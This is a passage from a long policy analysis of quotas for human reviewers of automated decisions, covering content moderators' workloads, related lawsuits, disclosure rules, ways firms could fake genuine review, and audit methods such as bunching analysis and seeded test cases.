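Suppose the law caps the hypothetical insurer's reviewers at 90 cases in a six-hour day, an average of four minutes each, and the insurer also makes 90 its quota. One day, 20 of a reviewer's files need ten minutes each. That leaves 160 minutes for the other 70, or less than two and a half minutes each. Without the quota, the reviewer could give 40 of them the usual four minutes and leave 30 for the next day. The cap still keeps the average at four minutes, but with the quota the reviewer can spend longer on hard files only by rushing the rest. The 2012 mortgage settlement banned volume-based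 pay that encouraged haste, and the federal rule on Pap smears forbids laboratories to use its maximum caseload as a performance target.

Some of the most detailed accounts of quotas come from content moderators, who decide whether posts flagged by users or software break a platform's rules. Many work for contractors, but the platforms largely set the performance measures, according to *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international union federation UNI Global Union.

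### How platforms measure moderation

TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the moderation industry's professional association, distinguishes several measures. "Closes" are items the platform has finished with, whether a person or software made the decision. "Actions" are decisions that changed something, such as removing a post. Review time, or handling time, is how long a moderator takes to consider an item. Response time runs from the user's report to the decision, and the item usually spends most of that time in a queue.

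Platforms generally measure accuracy by having an auditor recheck past decisions, so the score is how often the auditor agrees with the moderator. The auditor may also be wrong or in a hurry. Moderators in India had a target of 95%, according to NRI Affairs.

A moderator can get a high score without examining anything. If software labels every item in advance and is right 95% of the time, a moderator who accepts every label will score about 95% with an auditor who makes no mistakes. If the auditor also tends to accept the labels, a moderator who corrects a wrong label may lose points.

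The employer can count every item a moderator closes, but an accuracy score based on a sample depends partly on luck. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right 97% of the time will still miss a 95% target in about 19% of weeks. A moderator who slows down will close fewer items and may not get a higher score.

In Nairobi, employers also track decision speed and idle time, and use the results to decide bonuses, shifts and contract renewals, according to workers' testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026). One former worker said that people could also lose their bonuses for disagreeing with automated quality assessments. An insurer that assessed its reviewers this way would give them a financial incentive to agree with an automated system.

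### From quotas to seconds

The moderators Tania Chatterjee studied in India usually had a quota of 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves 19.2 seconds per item, or 16.8 seconds if they took an hour of breaks.

Others have reported lower quotas. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by Equidem, a group that investigates labour abuses, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* reports that workers in Colombia and Kenya told Equidem they reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) gives an older figure of 900 videos a day for a TikTok moderator in Colombia. Zeale relays an account from the Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' own research,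 that moderators for Meta's contractor Sama in Nairobi had to act on each item within 50 seconds.

| Reported by | Moderators | Reported figure | Seconds per item in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland, 2025 | India | about 1,500 items a shift | 19 |
| Altiorem, from Equidem's 2025 report | Colombia and Kenya | 700 to 1,000 cases a shift | 29 to 41 |
| The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2022 | TikTok, Colombia | 900 videos a day | 32 |
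| Zeale | Sama, Kenya | 50 seconds an item | 50 |

These figures come from workers, not from the platforms, and some are hard to reconcile. Equidem's interviewees also said they had 7 to 12 seconds per case, but 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes. Breaks, waiting and a few long cases might fill the rest of the shift, or the workers may have given the limit for their fastest queue. An inspector would need the employer's written targets and logs to explain the gap.

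These averages make it hard to believe that moderators routinely study context, though they don't prove that moderation is nominal, since a few seconds may be enough to recognise a pornographic photograph. One moderator in Tunisia told UNI that daily targets had more than doubled in a year and that staff had to play videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Even at triple speed, a one-minute video takes 20 seconds to watch, slightly longer than the Indian average for viewing and deciding combined.

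### What people do to meet the number

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. Chatterjee watched some of them work by screen share and saw them pick items they could assess quickly, leaving complex ones pending. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps, while making it less visible (de-ranking) took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. One said they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". Moderators also relied on tools that remove flagged words because this was faster than judging posts themselves.

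Sixteen interviews can't show how common these shortcuts are or how many wrong decisions they cause. But wherever reviewers need more time to override the machine than to approve its recommendation, a quota gives them a similar reason to approve, even when they have doubts.

Pay can strengthen the incentive. UNI found moderators who got up to half their pay from bonuses tied to speed and output. In Equidem's interviews the share reached 70%, and one worker in Ghana put it at 72%, according to Altiorem. If a reviewer's bonus grows with every case, a cap limits the rush, but the reviewer is still rewarded for reaching the cap.

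UNI surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty. As a union federation, it may have reached people who were unusually unhappy with their jobs. Still, some of their complaints are specific enough for an inspector to check. A moderator in Portugal said that some colleagues, especially on the evening shift, handled three or four times as much content as others. Several moderators said they switched off the tool that blurs disturbing images because it slowed them down.

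### The lawsuits in Kenya, Ghana and Spain

In Kenya, the former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and about 185 others followed in 2023. Their claims include forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination, unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Newsday reported that the 2023 group is seeking $1.6 billion.

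Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it and that it did not employ the moderators. According to Conflict of Laws, a Kenyan judge nevertheless held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they used its software. Meta then lost an appeal over jurisdiction. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that Meta, Sama and a later contractor, Majorel, deny the claims and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

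In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta official, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination. The moderators dispute her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Her answers could help establish whether Meta monitored the moderators' pace, and so whether Meta or Sama could have enforced the quotas. The court had not yet set a date for the main hearing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called in November for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

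Another 30 former workers sued Meta and Sama in 2026 over work that included labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses. They want the court to void the non-disclosure agreements they signed, one of which allegedly had no end date. Such agreements could keep reviewers from telling an inspector their quotas. Sama had announced 1,108 redundancies in April, after Meta ended its work with the Nairobi office (Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026)).

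Meta's moderation work had meanwhile moved to other countries. eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana* reports about 150 moderators at a site in Accra. They work for Majorel, owned by the French company Teleperformance. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported allegations of "punishing targets", low pay and psychological trauma there. Teleperformance replied that it had a wellbeing programme and paid a base salary more than double the minimum wage. Meta said its contracts required counselling and pay above the local industry standard. Neither reply, as reported, specified the targets. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ghana* described a lawsuit as still in preparation.

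The contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. Telus had agreed the terms with the main unions, but a smaller union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the redundancies, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those laid off had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination.

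Quotas are part of the background to these disputes but not the subject of the main claims, so the moderators could win without any court deciding how many items a person can properly review in a day. If a country did limit quotas, the work might move elsewhere. A law on automated decisions could avoid this by applying to every decision about the country's residents, wherever the reviewer works.

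### The alliance's demands and the move to AI

Moderators from nine countries formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi in April 2025 (UNI Global Union, *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance*, 2025). The alliance demands an end to quotas for the most disturbing material and a limit of one hour a day on each person's exposure to it. For other content, it wants employers to adjust targets for complexity, disclose them when hiring, and employ enough people that nobody has to skip a break. It also wants workers to be able to challenge algorithmic decisions about their pay, promotion or dismissal.

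Adjusting a target for complexity amounts to using case weights. Abolishing quotas for disturbing material may also be practical, since Telus estimates that such material is less than 5% of what its moderators review, according to Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*. But the share may be much higher for moderators assigned to specialised queues. One moderator told UNI of a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit content to a single worker.

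Telus told Context that it already complied with the alliance's demands. Meta said it audits contractors to check that they provide the required support. Telus's answer is difficult to reconcile with what moderators told UNI. Publishing the targets would help settle the matter.

Some moderators now expect to lose their jobs to AI. In 2025, TikTok planned to replace a Berlin moderation team of about 150 people with AI and outside contractors. The union ver.di called strikes that July and demanded severance of three years' pay and an extra year's notice, but TikTok declined to negotiate with it. The dispute was about job losses rather than the pace of work. Not every closure is due to AI; Meta said it had moved the Barcelona work to other locations.

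AI may make an old quota harder to meet for the moderators who remain. UNI argues that software leaves people with more complex cases. Suppose that 80% of items take ten seconds and 20% take a minute. The average is 20 seconds, and a moderator can review 1,440 items in eight hours. If software handles three quarters of the easy items, half of the rest are hard, the average rises to 35 seconds, and the moderator can review only about 820. If the employer keeps the quota at 1,440, moderators will have to review harder cases faster. The same would happen at a benefits office that let software decide the simple claims by itself and left its reviewers' quota unchanged.

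### What the Digital Services Act makes public

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish reports every six months on how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, and on those people's qualifications, training and support. Under Article 15, platforms report how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how often they reversed a decision.

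Under Article 20(6), a platform must decide complaints about its moderation decisions, such as the removal of a user's post, "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The provision doesn't say how many decisions one person may supervise, so a platform could try to satisfy it with nominal sign-off.

These reports don't contain enough information to calculate a reliable capacity ratio. A platform might report, for example, 1,000 moderators for one language and 45 million removals or other restrictions decided by people over six months. If each moderator worked 125 days at six hours a day, together they had 2.7 billion seconds, or 60 seconds per restriction. But moderators also review posts that they leave up. If they restricted one in five of the posts they reviewed, they reviewed 225 million posts and had 12 seconds for each.

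The law does not require platforms to publish the number of posts that moderators reviewed and left up, the hours they worked or their quotas. A headcount may include part-time staff, and someone who moderates in three languages may be counted three times. The median time for deciding complaints doesn't measure how long moderators spend on them, because a complaint can wait two days in a queue and then be reviewed in 20 seconds.

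Complaints would still be the best place to start, since platforms have to count all of them, whatever the outcome. If a platform also published the hours its staff spent on complaints and how many it decided with a person's involvement, anyone could work out the average review time. Article 42 covers the staff who handle complaints, but it doesn't clearly require a separate figure for them, and it doesn't require platforms to report hours.

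### Warehouse quota laws as a model

Several American states regulate warehouse quotas directly. California's law, AB 701, took effect in 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar ones. In California, large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them and of the penalties for missing it. Workers don't have to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. Workers who believe a quota has prevented any of these can request a copy of it and 90 days of their own work-speed data.

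A similar disclosure rule would be useful for reviewers of automated decisions. A benefits office with a written quota of 200 cases in a seven-hour day expects a decision every 126 seconds. An inspector with that document doesn't need to estimate the expected pace from rosters, and the office can't blame the pace on an unusually busy week. The alleged expectation of one minute per lawsuit served as similar evidence in the case against the Hanna law firm.

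Employers may deny having quotas. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas and appealed. California defines a quota partly by the punishment for missing it, so a target rewarded with a bonus might fall outside the law, even if the bonus makes up half of someone's pay. A rule for reviewers should also cover bonuses and rankings.

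The ban on quotas that prevent breaks would do less to improve review. The imaginary benefits office could allow an hour for lunch and still expect a decision every 17 seconds. A ban on quotas that prevent genuine review would address this, but a regulator would have to show how long a genuine review takes, which is as hard for a quota as for a cap.

A narrower rule might avoid part of that problem by forbidding employers to count against a reviewer's quota or bonus the time spent requesting missing documents or overriding the machine. A reviewer who suspected an error would then no longer lose money by looking into it. Reviewers could abuse the exemption by overriding correct decisions, so someone would have to check a sample of the overrides.

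## Meeting the ratio without reviewing, and how it is detected

A firm can meet a caseload cap or a minimum review time by giving its reviewers more time for each file. It can also leave the reviews as they are and change which cases and people it counts, what the clock records, or what a reviewer has to do. The table lists ten such methods. "Documented" means something like the method has happened, even if in other work or without intent to deceive. "Foreseeable" means a limit would reward the method, but the workload disputes described so far offer no clear example.

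| What changes | Method | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Listing people who do not review | Documented | Texas counted child welfare staff who were on leave |
| Count | Bundling many decisions into one case | Foreseeable | An insurer counts a family's twelve claims as one |
| Count | Adding easy cases | Foreseeable | An office sends its reviewers routine approvals as well as refusals |
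| Count | Relabelling decisions as outside the rule | Documented | Employers regarded software that in effect rejected applicants as mere support |
| Clock | Leaving cases open | Foreseeable | A reviewer opens twenty files and goes to lunch |
| Clock | Simulating activity | Documented | A US bank dismissed staff over faked keyboard activity |
| Clock | Waiting for a timer | Foreseeable | A reviewer reads the news until the "approve" button works |
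| Task | Letting the machine write the reviewer's reasons | Foreseeable | A language model drafts a paragraph for each approval |
| Task | Hiding the evidence | Documented | A debt collection lawyer approved lawsuits from a summary, without the contracts |
| Task | Discouraging overrides | Documented | Some managers in Polish employment offices forbade them |

### Changing the count

Payroll records and rosters can expose reviewers who exist only on paper, but bundling, which counts several decisions as one, needs a different check. If the hypothetical insurer groups its 9,000 daily decisions into 3,000 "customer files", the average review time rises from 28.8 seconds per decision to 86 seconds per file, though nobody has read anything more carefully. An inspector could detect this by counting the decisions in the letters that customers receive.

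Adding easy cases can help a firm meet a rule that sets a percentage, such as a full review for 95% of cases. It doesn't help with a simple cap, because each added case uses up part of the allowance. English hospitals illustrate the arithmetic, though not as an example of cheating. Their emergency departments are supposed to admit, transfer or discharge 95% of patients within four hours of arrival. In 2025–26 the major departments did so for 60.9% of their 17.1 million visits, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The national figure was 74.9%, mainly because it included 10.2 million visits to minor injury units, which nearly always met the limit. If visits to those units had doubled and nothing else had changed, the national figure would have been about 81%. A rule for reviewers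 should therefore require separate figures for each type of case.

Relabelling is harder to catch in the logs, because the relabelled decisions no longer appear there. For example, the firm may say that its software only ranks applicants. An inspector can then check what happened to the applicants ranked last. If the firm refused 99% of them, the ranking was in effect the decision.

### Changing the clock

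In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees of its wealth and investment management unit. In filings with the industry's regulator, the bank gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). Devices that imitate a moving mouse cost less than $20.

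Nothing indicates that these employees were approving automated decisions. The case is relevant because some employers treat keyboard and mouse activity as evidence of work, and a reviewer subject to a minimum review time would have a similar reason to fake that activity. These employees allegedly deceived the bank, which had an interest in catching them. A firm that wants nominal sign-off to look genuine has no such interest, and might supply the software itself.

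Reviewers can inflate their logged review time without any device by leaving cases open. A reviewer who opens twenty files at once, goes away and approves them all an hour later has logged an hour for each. An inspector can detect this by adding up the times, because twenty hours of review in one hour is impossible, like the 168-hour weeks that some American doctors appeared to bill. Counting each minute once and dividing it among the files open at the time corrects the log. Adding up the times would not catch a reviewer who opened the files one by one and waited before approving each.

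### Changing the task

Regulators may ask reviewers to write down their reasons, hoping this will make them think. But a language model can produce a plausible paragraph that mentions the claimant's income and the relevant rule, and the reviewer can paste it in without reading the file. One defence is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. Ghanem suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the recorded judgment differs from the recommendation. If the two never differ, reviewers may be finding out the recommendation beforehand some other way. Reviewers who record a judgment first may still abandon it, as the heart-sound trial showed.

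To check whether a firm hides evidence from its reviewers, an inspector should sit at a reviewer's desk and try to find the documents that would prove a recommendation wrong. The logs should also record which documents each reviewer opened, not just how long the case was on screen.

A firm can discourage overrides without banning them, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval for each one. The inspector can compare the number of steps and minutes needed to approve a case with the number needed to override it. The inspector can also check whether reviewers can lose bonuses for disagreeing with the software, as moderators in Nairobi reportedly could.

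### What a deadline does to the record

The effect of a time limit can be visible in the data. The four-hour target for English emergency departments took effect in 2004, initially for 98% of patients. Hospital managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, more than twice the average payment it received for an emergency patient. Many hospitals installed computer systems that alerted doctors as a patient approached the limit. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye plotted how long patients spent in the departments in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019) and found a very large spike at four hours.

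Some hospitals met the four-hour A&E target without treating anyone faster. According to the BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?*, one common trick was to make ambulances queue outside so that the clock didn't start. Gruber and colleagues also found that the target led doctors to admit more patients to hospital. The extra patients received little further treatment there, which suggests that many were admitted just to stop the clock.

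Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among patients whose waits the target affected, so the spike is not proof that the target harmed them. The target shortened their time in the department by 21 minutes on average. The reduction in deaths varied with the waiting time saved, not with the number of extra admissions, so faster treatment is the likelier cause. These estimates depend on a model of how long people would have waited without the target, because England had no systematic data from before it. They also assume that the patients whom doctors moved to just under four hours were otherwise similar to the rest. Gruber and colleagues checked this against patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference. A spike shows that a limit changed behaviour, but judging whether the change was good or bad requires separate evidence.

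English hospitals last met the 95% standard nationally in 2013–14. Since 2023 the health service has set lower interim targets, most of which apply only to March. In March 2026 the figure was 77.1%, about two points above the average for the year. A firm that knew its reviewers' caseloads would be measured in only one month could borrow staff for that month, much as American nursing homes tended to have more staff around inspections.

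Patent examiners, who must complete a quota of work every two weeks, produce a different kind of spike. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, studied nearly two million American applications and found that roughly half of examiners' first decisions were dated the last day of the two-week period. At an even pace, about a tenth would fall on that day.

Decisions on the last day also included far fewer approvals. Frakes and Wasserman argue that rushed examiners issued quick "shotgun" rejections because a first rejection isn't final, so they could examine the application properly in a later round. Applicants often overcame these rejections. Bunching also increased when examiners began working from home, where supervisors could not watch them. There could also be innocent reasons for the bunching. Examiners might finish reports throughout the period and submit them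 together, or leave the difficult applications until last. Saving hard cases for last could explain some of the rejections, but it does not so easily explain why bunching increased when examiners began working from home.

Patent examiners granted more patents when promotion reduced their review time, but rejected more applications just before a deadline. Both responses saved time. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that hurried reviewers always approve, because they may choose whichever answer is easier to give or to correct later.

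In 2011 the Patent Office added bonuses based on the average number of days examiners took to complete reviews, which gave them a reason to finish work every day. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) reports that the share of first decisions made on the last day promptly fell by about half. Before the reform, applications decided on that day were much less likely to be approved in the first round, but afterwards the difference was essentially zero. Reviews also became quicker overall without becoming less accurate, judging by how often they matched the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. A daily caseload limit might likewise prevent a rush at the end of the month, but it would also penalise a firm for one unusually busy day.

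### Bunching analysis, step by step

Bunching analysis compares the number of cases at a threshold with the number expected there. Patients pile up just before the four-hour maximum, whereas approvals would pile up just after a minimum review time.

Suppose a law requires reviews to last at least 120 seconds, and a firm's logs contain 10,000 approvals for one month. An inspector could proceed as follows:

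1. Sort the approvals into bands of ten seconds.
2. Look at the bands well above the minimum. Here the counts fall smoothly, by ten approvals per band.
3. Extend that line back to 120 seconds to estimate how many approvals each lower band would contain without bunching.
4. Subtract the estimates from the actual counts.

| Seconds open | Expected approvals | Actual approvals | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
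| 120–129 | 370 | 3,070 | 2,700 |
| 130–139 | 360 | 630 | 270 |
| 140–149 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 5,950 | 5,950 | 0 |
| Total | 7,030 | 10,000 | 2,970 |

The excess is 2,970 approvals, or about 30% of the total. Without the minimum, reviewers would probably have approved these cases sooner. An expert who finished properly after 90 seconds and then had to wait would be in the same band as someone who never looked at the case, so the excess does not measure how many reviews were nominal. Even a firm whose reviewers were all conscientious would have some excess if many of its cases were simple.

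Logs from before the law took effect can help show whether a spike in approvals just after the 120-second minimum comes from fast experts or from reviewers waiting for the timer. If the quickest 30% of approvals used to take between 60 and 119 seconds, the minimum mostly just delays fast reviewers. If most of those approvals took under ten seconds, reviewers are now probably waiting for the timer. The inspector could also compare decisions inside and outside the spike, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patents. If reviewers catch 75% of known errors in longer reviews but only 10% in reviews that end just after 120 seconds, fast experts are unlikely to explain the spike.

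The expected counts depend on the line fitted through the higher bands, so a different curve would give a different excess. A spike of 2,700 would appear with any reasonable curve, but one of 50 might not. A firm that knows about the method can also avoid a spike by having software approve the cases after random delays.

### Comparing time with the length of the file

Random delays would be easier to detect because they wouldn't depend on the content of the cases. People who read files generally take longer on long ones. Suppose one reviewer averages 3 minutes on five-page files and 14 minutes on fifty-page files, while another averages 125 seconds on the short files and 130 seconds on the long ones. The second reviewer probably isn't reading the long files.

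There may be a good reason for this, such as the deciding fact always being on the first page or the software producing a one-page summary of every file. To check, the inspector can place an error deep in some long files and see whether the second reviewer catches it. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a fifty-page file may consist mostly of standard terms. Comparisons work best between reviewers who handle the same kind of case, so that unusual files affect them all.

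A sophisticated firm could program its delays to grow with the number of pages, so inspectors should vary their checks and not publish all of them in advance.

### The limits of override rates

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject. Ghanem proposes comparing it with the machine's measured error rate, and holds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is reasonable for large numbers of cases but too strict for small ones. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer with 100 cases has a 37% chance of receiving no errors. With 1,000 cases the chance is about 0.004%, so a reviewer with no overrides has almost certainly approved some mistakes. That reviewer may still have read the files but trusted the machine too much.

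A higher override rate is not much more reassuring, because the firm can set a target for it. Suppose the benefits office's software is wrong in 5% of its 3,000 daily recommendations, and the manager tells the two employees to override 5%. The easiest way to comply is to pick 150 cases at random and override them. On average, only 7.5 of those recommendations would be wrong, so the employees would correct 7.5 errors and overturn 142.5 correct recommendations. The override rate would match the error rate, but the number of wrong decisions would rise from 150 to 285.

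An inspector should ask how many overrides were right, and have someone independent examine a sample of overrides and approvals. The sample should exclude overrides that changed only a code or a sentence in the letter, since a firm could use these to raise the override rate without changing any outcome.

### Cases with known errors

Airports have long used a more direct test, called threat image projection. X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and the system records whether the screener notices. Screeners who report something learn immediately whether it was fake. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

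A seeded case would do the same for an automated decision. The inspector puts a file with a known error in the queue, such as a recommendation to refuse a claim when a document in the file proves that the claimant qualifies. If the reviewer approves the recommendation, the system records a miss and stops the refusal letter from going out. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

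Seeded cases may also improve reviews. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and a reviewer who works with an accurate machine rarely sees an error. Airports typically add fake threats to between 1% and 4% of bags, partly to keep screeners alert.

How many seeded cases an inspector needs depends on the question. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a catch rate *p*, the usual approximation is

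*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

If reviewers catch about 80% of errors, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes 62 seeded cases, and estimating it to within five points takes 246. A reviewer who handles 90 cases a day, 2% of them seeded, would need about 137 working days to see 246 seeded cases. A firm with 100 such reviewers would collect that many in two days, but their average catch rate could hide a few people who catch nothing.

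Airport data give a similar figure for judging individuals. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 fake threats per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend for scores that have consequences for the screener, took 214, and 0.9 took 481. More fake threats were needed as the screeners' scores improved and became more alike. In the last six months, 0.9 would have required 728 fake threats, more than any screener had seen.

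It takes far fewer cases to show that a reviewer isn't looking at all. If careful reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors, the chance that a careful reviewer misses five in a row is about 1 in 3,000. If the errors are harder and careful reviewers catch only 40%, the chance is about 8%, and it takes ten misses in a row to bring it below 1%. A regulator who only wants to detect nominal sign-off could therefore give many reviewers a short test and reserve longer tests for those who do badly.

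The catch rate can also give a rough estimate of the share of cases reviewers examine. Suppose they catch 80% of errors in a supervised test but only 16% in their normal work. If they examine some cases fully and ignore the rest, they examine about 20% of cases (16 ÷ 80). They could also be glancing at every case and catching only the obvious errors. The time logs might show which they are doing, if the reviewers haven't falsified them.

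The catch rate is misleading on its own, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that individual cabin baggage screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags with no fake threat. Some of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, but the range is wide enough that a high catch rate could partly reflect a tendency to raise alarms. The queue should therefore also include seeded cases in which the machine is right, so the inspector can measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

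### How a firm could game seeded cases

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded fake cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake threat images. They considered 34% unrealistic, either because the object looked out of place or because no terrorist would have left it there. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for objects inside a bag. A seeded benefits claim might stand out because the claimant has no previous correspondence or because the same invented employer keeps appearing.

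Fake threats can still be useful when some are unrealistic. The airport analysed by Buser and colleagues also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more of these items, but they did better on the fakes than on the real ones. A catch rate of 90% on seeded cases therefore doesn't mean that reviewers would catch 90% of real errors. The rate is safer for comparing reviewers, or the same reviewers at different workloads.

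Familiarity with the test images can also inflate the scores. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, yet the average catch rate kept rising. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from recognizing the images. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

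A firm that runs its own tests has simpler ways to pass them without changing how it reviews real cases. It can seed only obvious errors, warn reviewers on test days, send the seeded cases to its best reviewers or leave bad results out of its report. These tactics are foreseeable, so an independent body should write the seeded cases, choose when they enter the queue and receive the results directly.

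The firm can still flag test cases if they are inserted through its own software. A regulator could avoid this by submitting fictitious applications as ordinary customers do, much as the airport's testers carried real items through security. It could not control whether the machine made a mistake on them, so it would need to submit many and follow up those that received a wrong recommendation. It would probably also need legal authority to invent applicants, and an arrangement to return any money they received.

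## What legal force a ratio should have

Suppose an inspector has checked an insurer's logs, payroll and rosters and confirmed that its reviewers have 28.8 seconds per case. A legislature still has to decide how the law should respond, for example by forbidding that pace or only requiring the insurer to publish it. The table sets out five designs for the law, using a limit of 90 cases per reviewer per day.

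| Design | Effect | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Nobody may review more than 90 cases | The regulator proves the count |
| Safe harbour | Review counts as genuine if nobody exceeds 90 | The firm proves the count, which ends the matter |
| Rebuttable presumption | Sign-offs above 90 count as nominal unless the firm shows otherwise | The regulator or customer proves the count, then the firm proves that its reviewers examined the cases |
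| One factor among several | A court weighs the pace alongside the reviewers' authority, competence and information | Usually, whoever challenges the decision proves that the review was nominal |
| Disclosure alone | The firm publishes the pace | Nobody has to prove anything about the review, but the firm is liable for false figures |

Two hypothetical firms show how differently these designs work. An insurer has twelve reviewers for 9,000 decisions a day, so each reviews 750 in six hours. They catch 10% of seeded errors. A credit union has two reviewers who check software's recommendations on 150 loan applications a day. They spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each and catch 80% of seeded errors. When one of them is ill for a week, the other handles all 150 applications a day at 2.4 minutes each and still catches 80% of the errors, because most are simple renewals.

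### Caps and safe harbours

A fixed cap would force the credit union to leave 60 applications a day undecided, or 300 by the end of the week. When both reviewers are back, they can handle 180 a day while 150 new ones arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another ten working days. The cap would have delayed hundreds of loans even though the applications were not being reviewed carelessly.

The insurer would have to hire 88 more reviewers or stop claiming that a person reviews every decision. Either would be an improvement. But the new reviewers could click through their 90 cases as fast as the old ones did, and a regulator who enforced only the cap would have no grounds to object. A cap is most useful against extreme workloads, like those of the busiest disability judges.

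A safe harbour is worse in this respect, because once the insurer had hired its 88 reviewers, it would be protected from challenge even if they still caught only 10% of seeded errors. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, staying under a cap raised the probability of genuine review from 50% to 70%. A safe harbour treats that 70% as certainty. It therefore gives the most legal force to the inference that review under the cap is genuine, which is the weaker of the two inferences a ratio supports.

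Firms like safe harbours because they know in advance whether they are protected, and this matters most to small firms. In a normal week the credit union could show its count of 75 cases per reviewer and wouldn't need a lawyer. In the week of illness it would lose this protection but would not be breaking the law. A legislature could also require a minimum catch rate in independent tests and still keep much of this certainty, though a firm with two reviewers would take a long time to accumulate enough seeded cases.

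Lawmakers have considered protections of this kind that did not use a caseload figure. The debt collection safe harbour that the CFPB dropped in 2020 depended on what a lawyer had reviewed. Colorado's 2024 AI law presumed that a company complied if it followed a recognised risk management framework. The legislature removed that presumption when it replaced the law in 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

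### A presumption needs a much higher threshold

If the presumption started at 90 cases, the credit union would have to defend the week in which it had 150. It has a good defence, since most of the files were renewals, but it may have kept no records to prove this, and a lawyer could cost more than the loans earn.

A higher threshold would spare the credit union from having to explain its caseload. Suppose a proper review takes four minutes on average and the fastest experts need a fifth of that, or 48 seconds. An expert working at that speed could review 450 cases in six hours. With the threshold at 450, the credit union would stay well below it, while the insurer, at 750, would have to explain itself. The average pace of 90 cases in six hours is sensible for planning how many people to hire, but a presumption needs a threshold that almost no genuine reviewer could exceed.

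The insurer could escape the presumption by hiring just eight more people, which would bring the load down to exactly 450 each, so staying below the threshold should not count in a firm's favour. A regulator should still be free to use dwell times, interviews or seeded cases to prove that sign-off is nominal.

Presumptions also differ in strength. In American federal civil cases, the default under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is that a presumption obliges the other side only to produce some evidence, and the burden of persuading the court does not shift. The insurer might then need little more than a manager's sworn statement that staff read every file. A stronger presumption would require the insurer to convince the court, which seems fairer here because the insurer can consult the logs and test its reviewers, and a customer cannot.

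A presumption could also help people like the Cigna plaintiffs, who had a company-wide average but little information about their own claims. It could apply to every decision a reviewer signed on a day when they exceeded the threshold. The insurer would then have to show what happened to the particular claim. It could still answer, as Cigna did, that it had not used the disputed software on that claim.

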